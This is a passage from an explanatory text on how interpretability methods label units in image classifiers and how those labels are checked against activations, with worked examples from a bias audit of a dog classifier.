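The reported failures include a unit for brass instruments that MILAN labelled as noodle dishes and a unit for dog faces and cupcakes whose label left out the cupcakes. Some descriptions were as vague as "similar color patterns". Sometimes MILAN described the area around the marked region instead of the region itself. In the dog classifier, that last error could cause a harmless unit for bulldog faces to be labelled "jungle", raising a false alarm.

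All seven networks were trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scenes, so the images in a chest X-ray audit would be very different from anything the annotators saw. Later researchers have mostly used general-purpose models instead of training a special description model, and they can replace these models when better ones appear.

### Testing candidates on generated pictures

All of these methods score labels on existing pictures, in which bulldogs and jungle may hardly ever appear apart. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, try to separate them by generating new pictures. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, works as follows:

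1. Add close-up crops of the most active regions to the probe set, and pick the pictures and crops that activate the unit most.
2. Have a captioning model, BLIP, describe each one.
3. Have a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarise what the captions have in common as five candidate labels.
4. Have an image generator, Stable Diffusion, draw ten pictures for each candidate.
5. Run the 50 new pictures through the classifier and rank them by the unit's activation.

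The program averages the squared ranks of each candidate's five best pictures and orders the candidates from lowest average to highest. It then multiplies the number of candidates below each one by the similarity between that candidate's generated pictures and the original exemplars, and chooses the candidate with the highest product. Because the ranks are squared, a single badly ranked picture can greatly worsen a candidate's average. A candidate with ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 averages 326, which is worse than the 146 of a candidate with ranks 10 to 14.

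For the "jungle" unit, the candidates might be "bulldog", "dog outdoors" and "jungle". If the generator draws bulldogs on sofas and pavements, those pictures won't activate the unit, so "bulldog" will score low. But the test depends on the generator not reproducing the training data's correlations. A generator that usually puts tigers among trees would make "tiger" look like a good label for a unit that detects trees.

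The captions are a more serious weakness because they usually start with the main subject and may never mention the background. If BLIP writes "a bulldog standing on the ground" fifteen times, "jungle" isn't among the candidates, and generating pictures from those candidates can't add it. The ranking also compares the candidates only with each other, so it produces a winner even when none of them activates the unit much. The auditor should check the activations before trusting the label. Zaigrajew and colleagues also blamed cropping for Describe-and-Dissect's vague labels.

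### Proposing, drawing and trying again

Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates once and stops. LINE, the 2026 method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses the results of each test to choose the next candidate:

1. Measure the unit's activation on 50 real pictures from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the names of the five best classes and five random ones on a scoreboard.
2. Show the scoreboard to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and have it propose a new concept of one to three words.
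3. Have an image generator draw five pictures of the concept, with varied lighting and camera angles.
4. Take the unit's mean activation on these pictures as the concept's score, and add it to the scoreboard.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Have the language model summarise the top three concepts in one broader concept, and score that too.

The highest score on the board becomes the label. To keep the scores comparable, LINE also scores the ten starting concepts on generated pictures.

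Zaigrajew and colleagues trace the process for one unit in a ResNet50 trained to recognise scenes. The scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the second round the language model proposed "flat surface", which scored 0.11. In the third it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, the highest score of any concept. The remaining rounds produced variations such as "iron" (0.23) and "heavy bar" (0.18), and two of them repeated concepts already on the scoreboard. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

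The trace also shows how LINE can miss a concept. After the third round, the language model proposed only gym equipment and never returned to pool tables, although they had the second-highest score. The unit may well represent both, but an auditor who reads only the label will think of gyms. The scoreboard also lists pool tables, which arguably makes it more valuable than the label for bias audits.

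The language model's proposals beat the starting list for 25% of units on average, and for up to 44%. This is a useful measure of what fixed lists miss, with two qualifications. First, the list contained only ImageNet's class names, and a longer one, such as CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words, would probably have included some of the new concepts. Second, a proposal counts as better if it gets a higher mean activation on five generated pictures, and with eleven extra attempts per unit, some proposals will score higher by chance. When the researchers doubled the number of rounds to twenty for two networks, the labels kept improving until about the fifteenth, so ten rounds miss some better labels.

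LINE can only name concepts that its image generator can draw. The generator drew other things when given abstract proposals such as "weighted axis". The results also depend on the list of concepts LINE starts with. In one test, LINE failed to find a feature for graduation clothes, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to unrelated starting concepts.

### Showing what does not activate the unit

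Contrastive Semantic Projection, also from 2026, gives the labeller a second set of pictures. Bouanani and colleagues pair the exemplars with similar pictures that activate the unit only weakly, such as cats without cartons for the carton unit. They use the pairs first to write candidate labels and then to choose among them.

A vision-language model, which can read pictures as well as text, proposes the candidate labels. It is given one grid of nine exemplars and another of the nine contrasting pictures, and has to name three things that all the exemplars share and the contrasting pictures lack. Across 200 units, this produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only the exemplars.

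For two of these units, the ordinary method of labeling from exemplars alone produced innocuous labels that missed a sensitive attribute a bias audit should catch. One unit's exemplars showed women doing various things, and the labels tended to name the activity. When the model also saw the contrasting pictures, which showed mainly men, its labels consistently named women. Another unit's exemplars showed mostly Asian men in business clothes, and with contrasting pictures added, the labels identified the men as Asian.

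To choose among the candidates, the program takes the CLIP embedding of each exemplar, e⁺, and removes part of what it shares with the embedding of its contrasting picture, e⁻:

v = e⁺ − γ (e⁺ · e⁻) e⁻

Here e⁺ · e⁻ is the similarity of the two embeddings, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The program adds up the results for all exemplars, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the total.

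If embeddings had only two numbers, one for "cat" and one for "carton", an exemplar that shows a cat in a carton might be (0.8, 0.6), and the contrasting picture of a cat alone (1, 0). Without the subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6, so the unit gets the label "cat". The similarity of the two pictures is 0.8. With γ = 1, the exemplar becomes (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), and the label changes to "carton". With γ = 0.5, it becomes (0.4, 0.6), and "carton" still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

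In real embeddings the concepts overlap, so the subtraction can remove too much. For one unit, the older methods correctly gave "elephant". The contrasting pictures showed other animals in similar surroundings, so with γ = 1 the program removed most of the animal concept from the exemplars and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant". The risk is greater when all the pictures look alike. In a test on a skin cancer model, the exemplars and the contrasting pictures had an average similarity of 0.96, and γ = 0.5 again worked better than 1.

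Contrasting pictures also helped avoid a false alarm in the skin cancer model. Several methods labelled one unit with the type of close-up photography used in its exemplars, which would have worried an auditor. The contrasting pictures were the same type of close-up, so photography couldn't be what set the exemplars apart. Contrastive Semantic Projection instead chose "longitudinal nail streaks", a medical sign.

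The method needs contrasting pictures that differ in the right way. When 97% of the bulldogs are in jungle, there may be no similar pictures of bulldogs in other settings, and the auditor will have to add some. Bouanani and colleagues also warn about units that activate only when two things appear together. If a unit activates only for a cat in a carton and the contrasting pictures show cats alone, the label may be just "carton". A unit for bulldogs in jungle could likewise be labeled just "jungle".

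### Naming the animal and missing the background

The most dangerous error for the dog classifier is the label "bulldog" on a unit that detects jungle. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for this error. The researchers studied two vision-language models, in which one network processes a picture and passes the result to a language model. They fed in a plain white picture, added the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to the vision network's activations, and had the language model describe what it saw. Because the picture is empty, the description can't pick up an irrelevant animal from it.

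The usual method shows a model the five strongest exemplars for a feature and asks for a label. For one feature, it described a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while the steered model described a tangle of thin branches with small dark berries. The researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active regions. In over 40% of these, the exemplar method named an animal where the steered model described a background. The rate over all features must be lower, because these were selected for disagreement, but nobody has measured it. Errors of this kind would hide a spurious background from an audit.

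The rate above 40% comes from exemplars shown as whole pictures with a heatmap laid over them. When the researchers blacked out everything except the active regions, the rate fell to between 6% and 8%. This complicates the case for heatmaps, which keep the picture recognisable. Neither display gave better labels on every test in the study, so an auditor can use both. A unit labelled "bird" with the heatmap and "branches" with the rest blacked out deserves a closer look.

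Steering doesn't apply directly to the dog classifier, which has no language model attached. It also requires the auditor to alter activations, which takes more access than recording them. On its own, steering gave worse labels than exemplars on most of the tests. Ferrando and colleagues got their best labels by steering the model while also showing it the exemplars, but with heatmaps, the labels from this combination still named an animal in nearly 40% of the same 300 cases.

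### Choosing a method

All the methods in this table need the unit's activations on a set of pictures. They differ in what else they need and what they leave out.

| Method | Also needs | Cannot name, or tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Pictures with outlined concepts | Anything nobody outlined; large backgrounds, at the usual cut-off |
| INVERT | Pictures tagged with concepts | Anything outside the tags and their combinations |
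| CLIP-Dissect | A word list and CLIP | Words not on the list; where in the picture the unit was active |
| MILAN | Its trained description models | Things unlike the pictures its annotators saw |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A captioning model, a language model and an image generator | Anything the captions leave out |
| LINE | A starting list, a language model and an image generator | Anything the generator can't draw; second meanings |
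| Contrastive Semantic Projection | A vision-language model, CLIP and similar pictures that don't activate the unit | Whatever the exemplars share with the contrasting pictures |

The auditor's access to the classifier may determine which method to use. With the first four methods and Contrastive Semantic Projection, the classifier's owner can run one batch of pictures and hand over the activations. Describe-and-Dissect and LINE create new pictures for each unit, so the auditor has to keep sending pictures to the owner, and LINE can't continue until the activations for those pictures come back.

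Labeling methods that generate images for each unit are slow to run on a whole layer. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 units. Describe-and-Dissect generates 50 images per unit, or about 100,000 in all. LINE generates about 105 per unit, or about 215,000 in all, though fewer if it reuses images of concepts it has already covered. It therefore makes sense to label every unit with CLIP-Dissect first, rank the units by their contributions to the class scores, and use the slower methods only on the top-ranked units.

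All of these may work poorly on specialised pictures. Bouanani and colleagues had to use GPT-5.2 for the skin cancer model because the smaller models they used elsewhere gave generic, non-medical labels. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) studied crop classifiers without using image-text models. They measured properties such as edges and texture in five patches of each picture, then used a program to search for logical combinations of these properties that described when a unit was active. On pictures held back for testing, 27.4% of 48,013 unit-property pairs passed. The share was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep layers, which are usually more interesting for an audit.

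Such labels are precise, since anyone can recompute the texture of a patch, but they are hard to use because a unit that responds to coarse texture might be detecting diseased leaves or dry soil. The share of pairs that passed also did not indicate how much a classifier depended on context. It was lowest for cassava (19.2%), where earlier tests had found strong dependence, and highest for sugarcane (40.5%), where the dependence was moderate.

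With any labeling method, some errors do more harm than others. If a label wrongly names a background or a sensitive attribute, the auditor will switch the unit off, alter some pictures, find no effect, and have wasted only an afternoon. But nobody will test a unit wrongly labeled with the object itself, because a bulldog classifier is supposed to contain a unit for bulldogs. A unit will also go untested if its label is a harmless substitute from a fixed list, such as "African chameleon", or gives only one of the unit's two meanings. It is therefore better to flag too many units than too few, by putting every suspected background and attribute on the word list, reading the runner-up labels as well as the winner, and checking units with reassuring labels using blacked-out exemplars and contrasting pictures.

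The auditor must also decide how to handle vague labels. A label such as "similar color patterns" neither suggests bias nor rules it out, and a program may give such a label to many units. In a network whose last layer feeds the class scores directly, the auditor can add up what these units contribute. If they contribute a third of the bulldog score, the audit should report that third as unexplained.

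## Checking that a label fits its unit

Once a program has labelled a unit in the dog classifier "jungle", the auditor should test the label on new pictures. A label implies that the unit activates strongly on pictures of the concept and weakly on everything else. It is too broad if it covers pictures that leave the unit inactive, as "animal" does for a unit that responds only to pets. It is too narrow if the unit also activates for other things, such as lawns and hedges for the "jungle" unit, or if the label gives only one of a polysemantic unit's meanings. Most common checks detect only one of these errors.

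### Four ways to score a label

For every test picture, the auditor needs the unit's activation and a judgement on whether the picture shows the concept. Three of the usual scores also need a threshold above which the unit counts as active, such as the top 5% of its activations. The definitions below follow Oikarinen and colleagues:

- **Recall** is the share of the active pictures that show the concept.
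- **Precision** is the share of the pictures showing the concept on which the unit is active.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the ratio from *Network Dissection*, with pictures counted instead of pixels: those that are active and show the concept, divided by those that are active, show the concept, or both.
- **Correlation** needs no threshold. If a is the unit's activation on a picture and c is 1 when the picture shows the concept and 0 when it doesn't, then

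r = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the label predicts the activations perfectly, up to a change of scale.

Oikarinen and colleagues calculate recall and precision by treating the label as a predictor of the unit. Some researchers instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two measures. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention each paper follows.

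The toy unit for pets shows how the scores differ. It activates on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

"Pet" and "animal" score equally well on recall, because both are true of all three active pictures. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" score equally well on precision, because the unit activates on every dog and every cat. "Pet" alone scores highest on both IoU and correlation. "Animal" has no correlation with the unit's activation, because it is true of all six pictures and so can't be used to predict which ones activate the unit.

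### Two sanity checks

A score is only useful if it falls when the label gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests on this idea. Both start with a unit, the right concept for it, and a list of the pictures that show the concept. In the missing labels test, they remove a random half of the pictures from the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random pictures until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

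They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often it fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall by more than that in both tests for over 90% of real units from vision and language models, and for over 90% of simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. F1 combines precision and recall in one number and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over a range of thresholds. The table gives the results on real units for these five and for six of the scores that failed.

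| Score | Fell with half the labels missing | Fell with twice the labels | Ranking of right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
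| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Accuracy is the share of pictures on which the label and the unit agree, including those where the label is absent and the unit is inactive. Suppose a unit matches its concept perfectly and the concept appears in one picture in 1,000. Deleting the label from half of those pictures creates a disagreement on one picture in 2,000, so accuracy falls from 1 to only 0.9995. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is. A unit for wheelchairs or headscarves is likely to activate on very few pictures, so an auditor needs a score that still works for rare concepts.

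The last column comes from a separate experiment on units whose meaning the researchers already knew, mostly the output units of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label using each metric, then measured how consistently the right pairs ranked above the wrong ones, on a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Correlation had the highest score. Precision did nearly as well as F1 despite failing a sanity check, possibly because few of the wrong labels in such an experiment are close to the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden units may behave differently from output units.

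Random deletions only crudely imitate a narrower word, so the researchers repeated the test with real categories. For 1,000 output units of a vision transformer, they replaced the correct label with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Recall didn't fall for any unit, but correlation fell for 99.6% of them.

Correlation is the safest single score for an auditor to use. Cosine similarity does as well in the table, but it depends on the unit's average activation. Researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, which doesn't change what the units respond to. Cosine similarity then lost almost all of its ability to identify the right labels, while the other scores stayed the same. The criterion that CLIP-Dissect and MILAN maximise when they choose a label passed with some settings and failed with others, which is another reason to check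 their labels with a different score from the one that produced them.

### What exemplars can confirm

The most common check is to show people a unit's exemplars and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, because people don't see pictures of the concept that leave the unit inactive. In the dog classifier, the label "outdoors" would pass this check for a unit that responds only to jungle. An auditor who then moved the bulldogs from jungle to a beach would not expect the unit to become inactive.

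Recall should expose labels that are too narrow, but only if the threshold is low enough. Recall for "jungle" may be 1 when only the 15 strongest pictures count as active, then drop when the top 5% do. The auditor should therefore compute recall at more than one threshold.

Researchers stop at exemplars mainly because of cost. Recall needs judgements on the active pictures only, while every other score needs them for the whole test set, and most pictures in the test set don't show the concept. One solution is to sample active pictures more heavily and then correct for it. Suppose a unit is active on 500 of 50,000 pictures, and raters judge 100 active and 100 inactive ones. They find the concept in 90 of the active pictures and 2 of the inactive ones. Each active picture in the sample stands for 5 pictures, and each inactive one for 495. The estimate is then 450 active pictures with the concept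 and 990 inactive ones, which gives

precision = 450 / (450 + 990) = 0.31

Without the correction, precision would appear to be 90 / 92 = 0.98, and the auditor would accept a label that is far too broad. The corrected figure is also very uncertain, because it depends on the two inactive pictures in which raters found the concept. With one such picture, precision would be 0.48, and with four it would be 0.19. Raters should therefore spend most of their time on the inactive pictures.

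When Oikarinen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, they knew of no study with human raters that used a score able to pass both sanity checks. The same group then ran one, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used raters' answers to estimate how well a label describes a unit's activations across all inputs. Because individual ratings are noisy, the researchers pooled several ratings of the same picture with a Bayesian method, which cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy about fivefold.

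### High scores for labels that fit badly

A popular shortcut for language models is to score a label on a mixture of exemplars and random inputs. The mixture is mostly uninformative about broad labels, because a handful of random inputs rarely includes the concept. In the table above, even correlation fails the extra labels test when researchers compute it this way.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. To score a label, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the label alone on ten passages, five with top activations and five random, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8.

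They tested each label for precision and recall. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated. They also checked these sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label.

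On average, the neurons did not activate on about a third of what their labels covered (precision 0.64), and half of what activated them lay outside the labels (recall 0.50). A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, did not activate on a "Thursday" but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons, so the GPT-4 labels did contain real information. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero.

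Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the score from the ten passages. A link would be hard to see because all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1, but sorting these high-scoring labels by score would not have helped an auditor find the ones with higher F1. Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

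Vague wording was a further problem. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where it is unclear whether pasta counts. Image labels can be vague too, and a checker has to decide whether a greenhouse counts as "jungle". The auditor should write down what counts before looking at the activations, because otherwise it is easy to stretch the label to fit whatever activates the unit.

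Huang and colleagues also checked whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of selected neurons with their values from the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, except on tasks with numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words did much better on all tasks. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

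### Tests on generated pictures

For images, the most widely used automatic check has been CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues introduced in *CoSy* (2024). An image generator draws pictures of the label, typically 50. The unit's activations on these pictures are then compared with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the ones held back from the classifier's training data. CoSy uses two scores. One is INVERT's AUC, which here compares each generated picture with each control picture. The other, the mean activation difference or MAD, is

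MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean on control pictures) / standard deviation on control pictures

The researchers tested CoSy on output units, whose correct labels are their class names. In four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly drawn names, so CoSy can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

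It is much worse at telling a correct label from one that is too narrow. Suppose the "jungle" unit responds equally to all greenery, and greenery appears in 10% of the control pictures. A generated picture of jungle activates the unit more than the 90% without greenery do, and more than about half of the remaining 10%, so the AUC for "jungle" is 0.95. The AUC for "greenery" is 0.95 by the same calculation, and MAD is also the same for both labels. If jungle appears in 1% of the control pictures, the IoU over the full set of control pictures would be 1 for "greenery" and 0.1 for "jungle".

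Oikarinen and colleagues trace this weakness to the control pictures, which nobody has checked for the concept. Some of them show jungle, but the test treats them all as pictures without it. Researchers who use generated pictures need a score that missing labels hardly affect, and a score like that fails the missing labels test.

A label that is too narrow can hide the bias an auditor is looking for. If a unit responds to women in general, "bride" may score as well as "woman" on generated pictures, and an auditor who reads "bride" will probably look for an effect of weddings. One remedy is to combine precision from generated pictures with recall from real ones to give F1, as Huang and colleagues do. Another is to have a model mark the concept in every picture, real or generated, so that no annotations are missing. Bouanani and colleagues (2026) check labels by the unit's activation on generated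 pictures, its AUC against 500 random photographs, and the correlation between its activations and CLIP's scores for the label on held-out pictures. Only the correlation can expose a label that is too narrow.

Generated pictures are also a poor test of vague labels. In the 2024 comparison, Kopf and colleagues labelled 50 units from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN, which is slightly worse than guessing. INVERT had an advantage because it selects labels by AUC. MILAN often produced labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Some of those labels may have been accurate, but an auditor could do little with them. Labels for earlier layers also scored lower for every method.

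### What LINE's scores show

LINE, which has a language model propose concepts over ten rounds, has the best CoSy scores of the methods compared in 2026. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested it on 100 units from each of six networks. They point out that neither AUC nor MAD passes both sanity checks. They also note that LINE selects labels by how strongly the unit activates on pictures generated from them, using the same image generator as CoSy. LINE therefore optimises something close to the CoSy score.

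For a more independent comparison, they also used SigLIP, an image-and-text model like CLIP, to rate how well real photographs matched the label, and correlated these ratings with the unit's activations. The table gives averages over all six networks and, for correlation, also over the four convolutional ones.

| Method | AUC (CoSy) | Correlation, all six | Correlation, four convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
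| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| LINE's starting list only | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect ranks last by AUC and is nearly tied with LINE by correlation on the convolutional networks. The average over these four networks is the fairer comparison because a bug in the Describe-and-Dissect software affected its labels for the two vision transformers. An auditor who chose a method by its CoSy score would have dismissed Describe-and-Dissect.

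The row for the starting list gives LINE's scores when it stops before the language model proposes anything and takes the best ImageNet class name. The extra rounds raise the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but barely change the correlation, which was higher for the starting list on three of the six networks. Many of the concepts the language model adds may therefore produce strong activations in generated pictures without describing the unit any better overall. When LINE used a different image generator from the one in CoSy, its AUC fell to 0.93 and its correlation stayed at 0.046, so a small part of its lead came from sharing a generator with CoSy.

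Some of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect also comes from the word lists. In 2024, Kopf and colleagues added the classifier's class names to CLIP-Dissect's list. Zaigrajew and colleagues left them out to keep to the method's default, although LINE starts from ImageNet's class names. On the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 with the class names and 0.87 without them, while LINE scored 0.97. The two CLIP-Dissect scores come from different samples of units. An auditor who uses CLIP-Dissect should add the class names.

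All of these correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.047 means that the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activations. This figure understates how useful the labels are, because SigLIP's ratings imperfectly measure whether a picture shows a concept, and no short label can predict the small differences among thousands of weak activations. Even so, the low correlations show that an AUC of 0.95 does not mean a label is "95% right".

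### How many pictures the check needs

A good score on the test pictures might also be luck, particularly when a program has tried 1,000 labels and kept the best. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how far a label's score on a set of pictures can be from its score on all the pictures that the set represents. They borrowed the reasoning used in machine learning theory to limit how far a classifier's error on its training data can be from its error on new data. The two problems are similar because both the label and the classifier are selected for doing well on a sample.

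For accuracy, the limit is

error ≤ √( ln(2m / δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of pictures, m is the number of candidate labels, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails for at least one candidate. Dividing δ among the m candidates accounts for the number of labels tried. With 50,000 pictures, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) = 10.6, and the error is at most √(10.6 / 100,000) = 0.01.

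For AUC, which the paper calls AUROC, the number of pictures that show the concept matters as well. If their share is q, the limit becomes

error ≤ √( ln(2m / δ) / (2q(1 − q)n) )

The error is √(10.6 / 9,000) = 0.03 for a concept in 10% of the pictures and √(10.6 / 99.9) = 0.33 for a concept in 0.1% of them. AUC is 0.5 for an unrelated label and 1 for a perfect one, so with an error of 0.33 the auditor can learn almost nothing about whether the label fits.

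The formula for accuracy also applies to recall, precision and IoU, but n counts only the pictures that enter the score. The table below gives the limits for a unit that is active on 5% of the 50,000 pictures. It uses the definitions of recall and precision given earlier, though Yan and colleagues swap the two names.

| Score | Pictures that count | Concept in 10% of pictures | Concept in 0.1% of pictures |
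|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AUC | All, but limited by the rarer group | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Recall | Active | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precision | Showing the concept | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| IoU | Active or showing the concept | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Accuracy has the smallest error, but it fails both sanity checks. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of pictures and its label is almost never true, such as "steam train" in a set of dog photographs. Accuracy is about 0.99 because the unit is inactive and the label is false on nearly 99% of the pictures. Even a very precise estimate of that accuracy wouldn't help the auditor judge whether the label fits the unit.

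For rare concepts, the error in IoU can be larger than the score itself, even though it looks small in the table. If 50 pictures show wheelchairs and the unit is active on 2,500, IoU can't exceed 50 / 2,500 = 0.02, which is less than the possible error of 0.05.

Adding pictures of the suspected concept solves most of this. If 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures showed wheelchairs instead of 50, the possible error in AUC would fall from 0.33 to 0.03. AUC and precision don't depend on how common the concept is, so the auditor can use them directly, provided the threshold stays the same. Recall, IoU and correlation do depend on it and need a correction like the one for raters above. Lengthening the list of candidate labels from 1,000 to CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 raises the limits by only 13%, so there is no statistical reason to leave a suspected attribute off the list.

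These limits describe the worst case, and the typical error is smaller. They account only for sampling error, and they hold only if the pictures are drawn independently from the kind of picture the auditor cares about. They don't cover a unit that behaves differently on data from another source, as BERT's unit 221 did. They also don't account for errors in the concept judgements. If CLIP mistakes classrooms for teachers, adding pictures will make the score more precise but won't correct it.

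### A set of labels instead of one

Two labels may score so similarly that a different sample of pictures would have reversed their order, and a single label hides this. Yan and colleagues make it visible with a bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one at hand:

1. Draw pictures at random from the probe set until the new set is as large as the original. A picture can come up several times or not at all.
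2. Run the labelling method on the new set and note the label.
3. Repeat both steps, for example 100 times.
4. Count how often each label won. Starting with the most frequent, collect labels until together they account for a chosen number of runs, such as 95.

The result is a set of labels. The runs can share the activations, which are the slowest part to compute, so 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect took only about 30% longer than one.

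The researchers can guarantee a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, assuming that this label is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin. If a set accounts for 95 of 100 runs and the right label isn't in it, that label won at most five runs. So few wins would be very unlikely when each run is likely to find the right label.

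The guarantee is therefore strong only if a single run is reliable, which takes many pictures and a clear margin. With 50,000 pictures and 1,000 candidates that each appear in 10% of them, the formula for AUC implies that a run will almost certainly find the right label if that label leads by 0.1, but it gives no guarantee if the lead is 0.05.

In a bias audit, the list of candidate labels may omit a bias that nobody suspected. A polysemantic unit also has no single right label, and near-synonyms such as "jungle" and "rainforest" will score almost the same.

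The bootstrap is still useful for measuring how much a label depends on the sample. Yan and colleagues applied it to *Network Dissection* and CLIP-Dissect on three networks. The table shows the share of runs that produced the most frequent label, and the average number of labels needed to account for 90% of the runs.

| Network | Network Dissection: top label | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Network Dissection: labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: labels for 90% |
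|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

On the ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect gave a unit a label other than its most common one in about a third of runs, so reporting one label per unit gives a false impression of certainty. Network Dissection was more consistent on two of the networks, and the researchers think this may be because it uses the position of the activation in the picture. On ConvNeXt, however, it gave a unit its most common label in just over a quarter of runs, so an auditor can't assume that a method that is stable on one classifier will be stable on another.

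A stable label can still be wrong, since *Network Dissection* may assign "crosswalk" to a unit that detects horizontal lines in all 100 runs. The bootstrap is more informative when the runs disagree. If a unit in the dog classifier gets "bulldog" in 60 runs and "jungle" in 35, the ordinary method would report only "bulldog", but the bootstrap's set of labels includes both, so the auditor knows to test each one.

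## Checking that the classifier relies on the unit

Suppose a classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves, and tests on new pictures confirm that one of its units detects snow. That unit may still have no effect on the score for "husky".

To check that the classifier relies on the unit, the auditor can multiply the unit's activation by its weight, compute a gradient, switch the unit off, or edit the snow out of the picture. The first two methods only predict what would happen if the activation changed, while switching the unit off changes it. Editing the picture is the strongest test because it changes the snow, which is what will vary when people use the classifier.

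### Multiplying weights by activations

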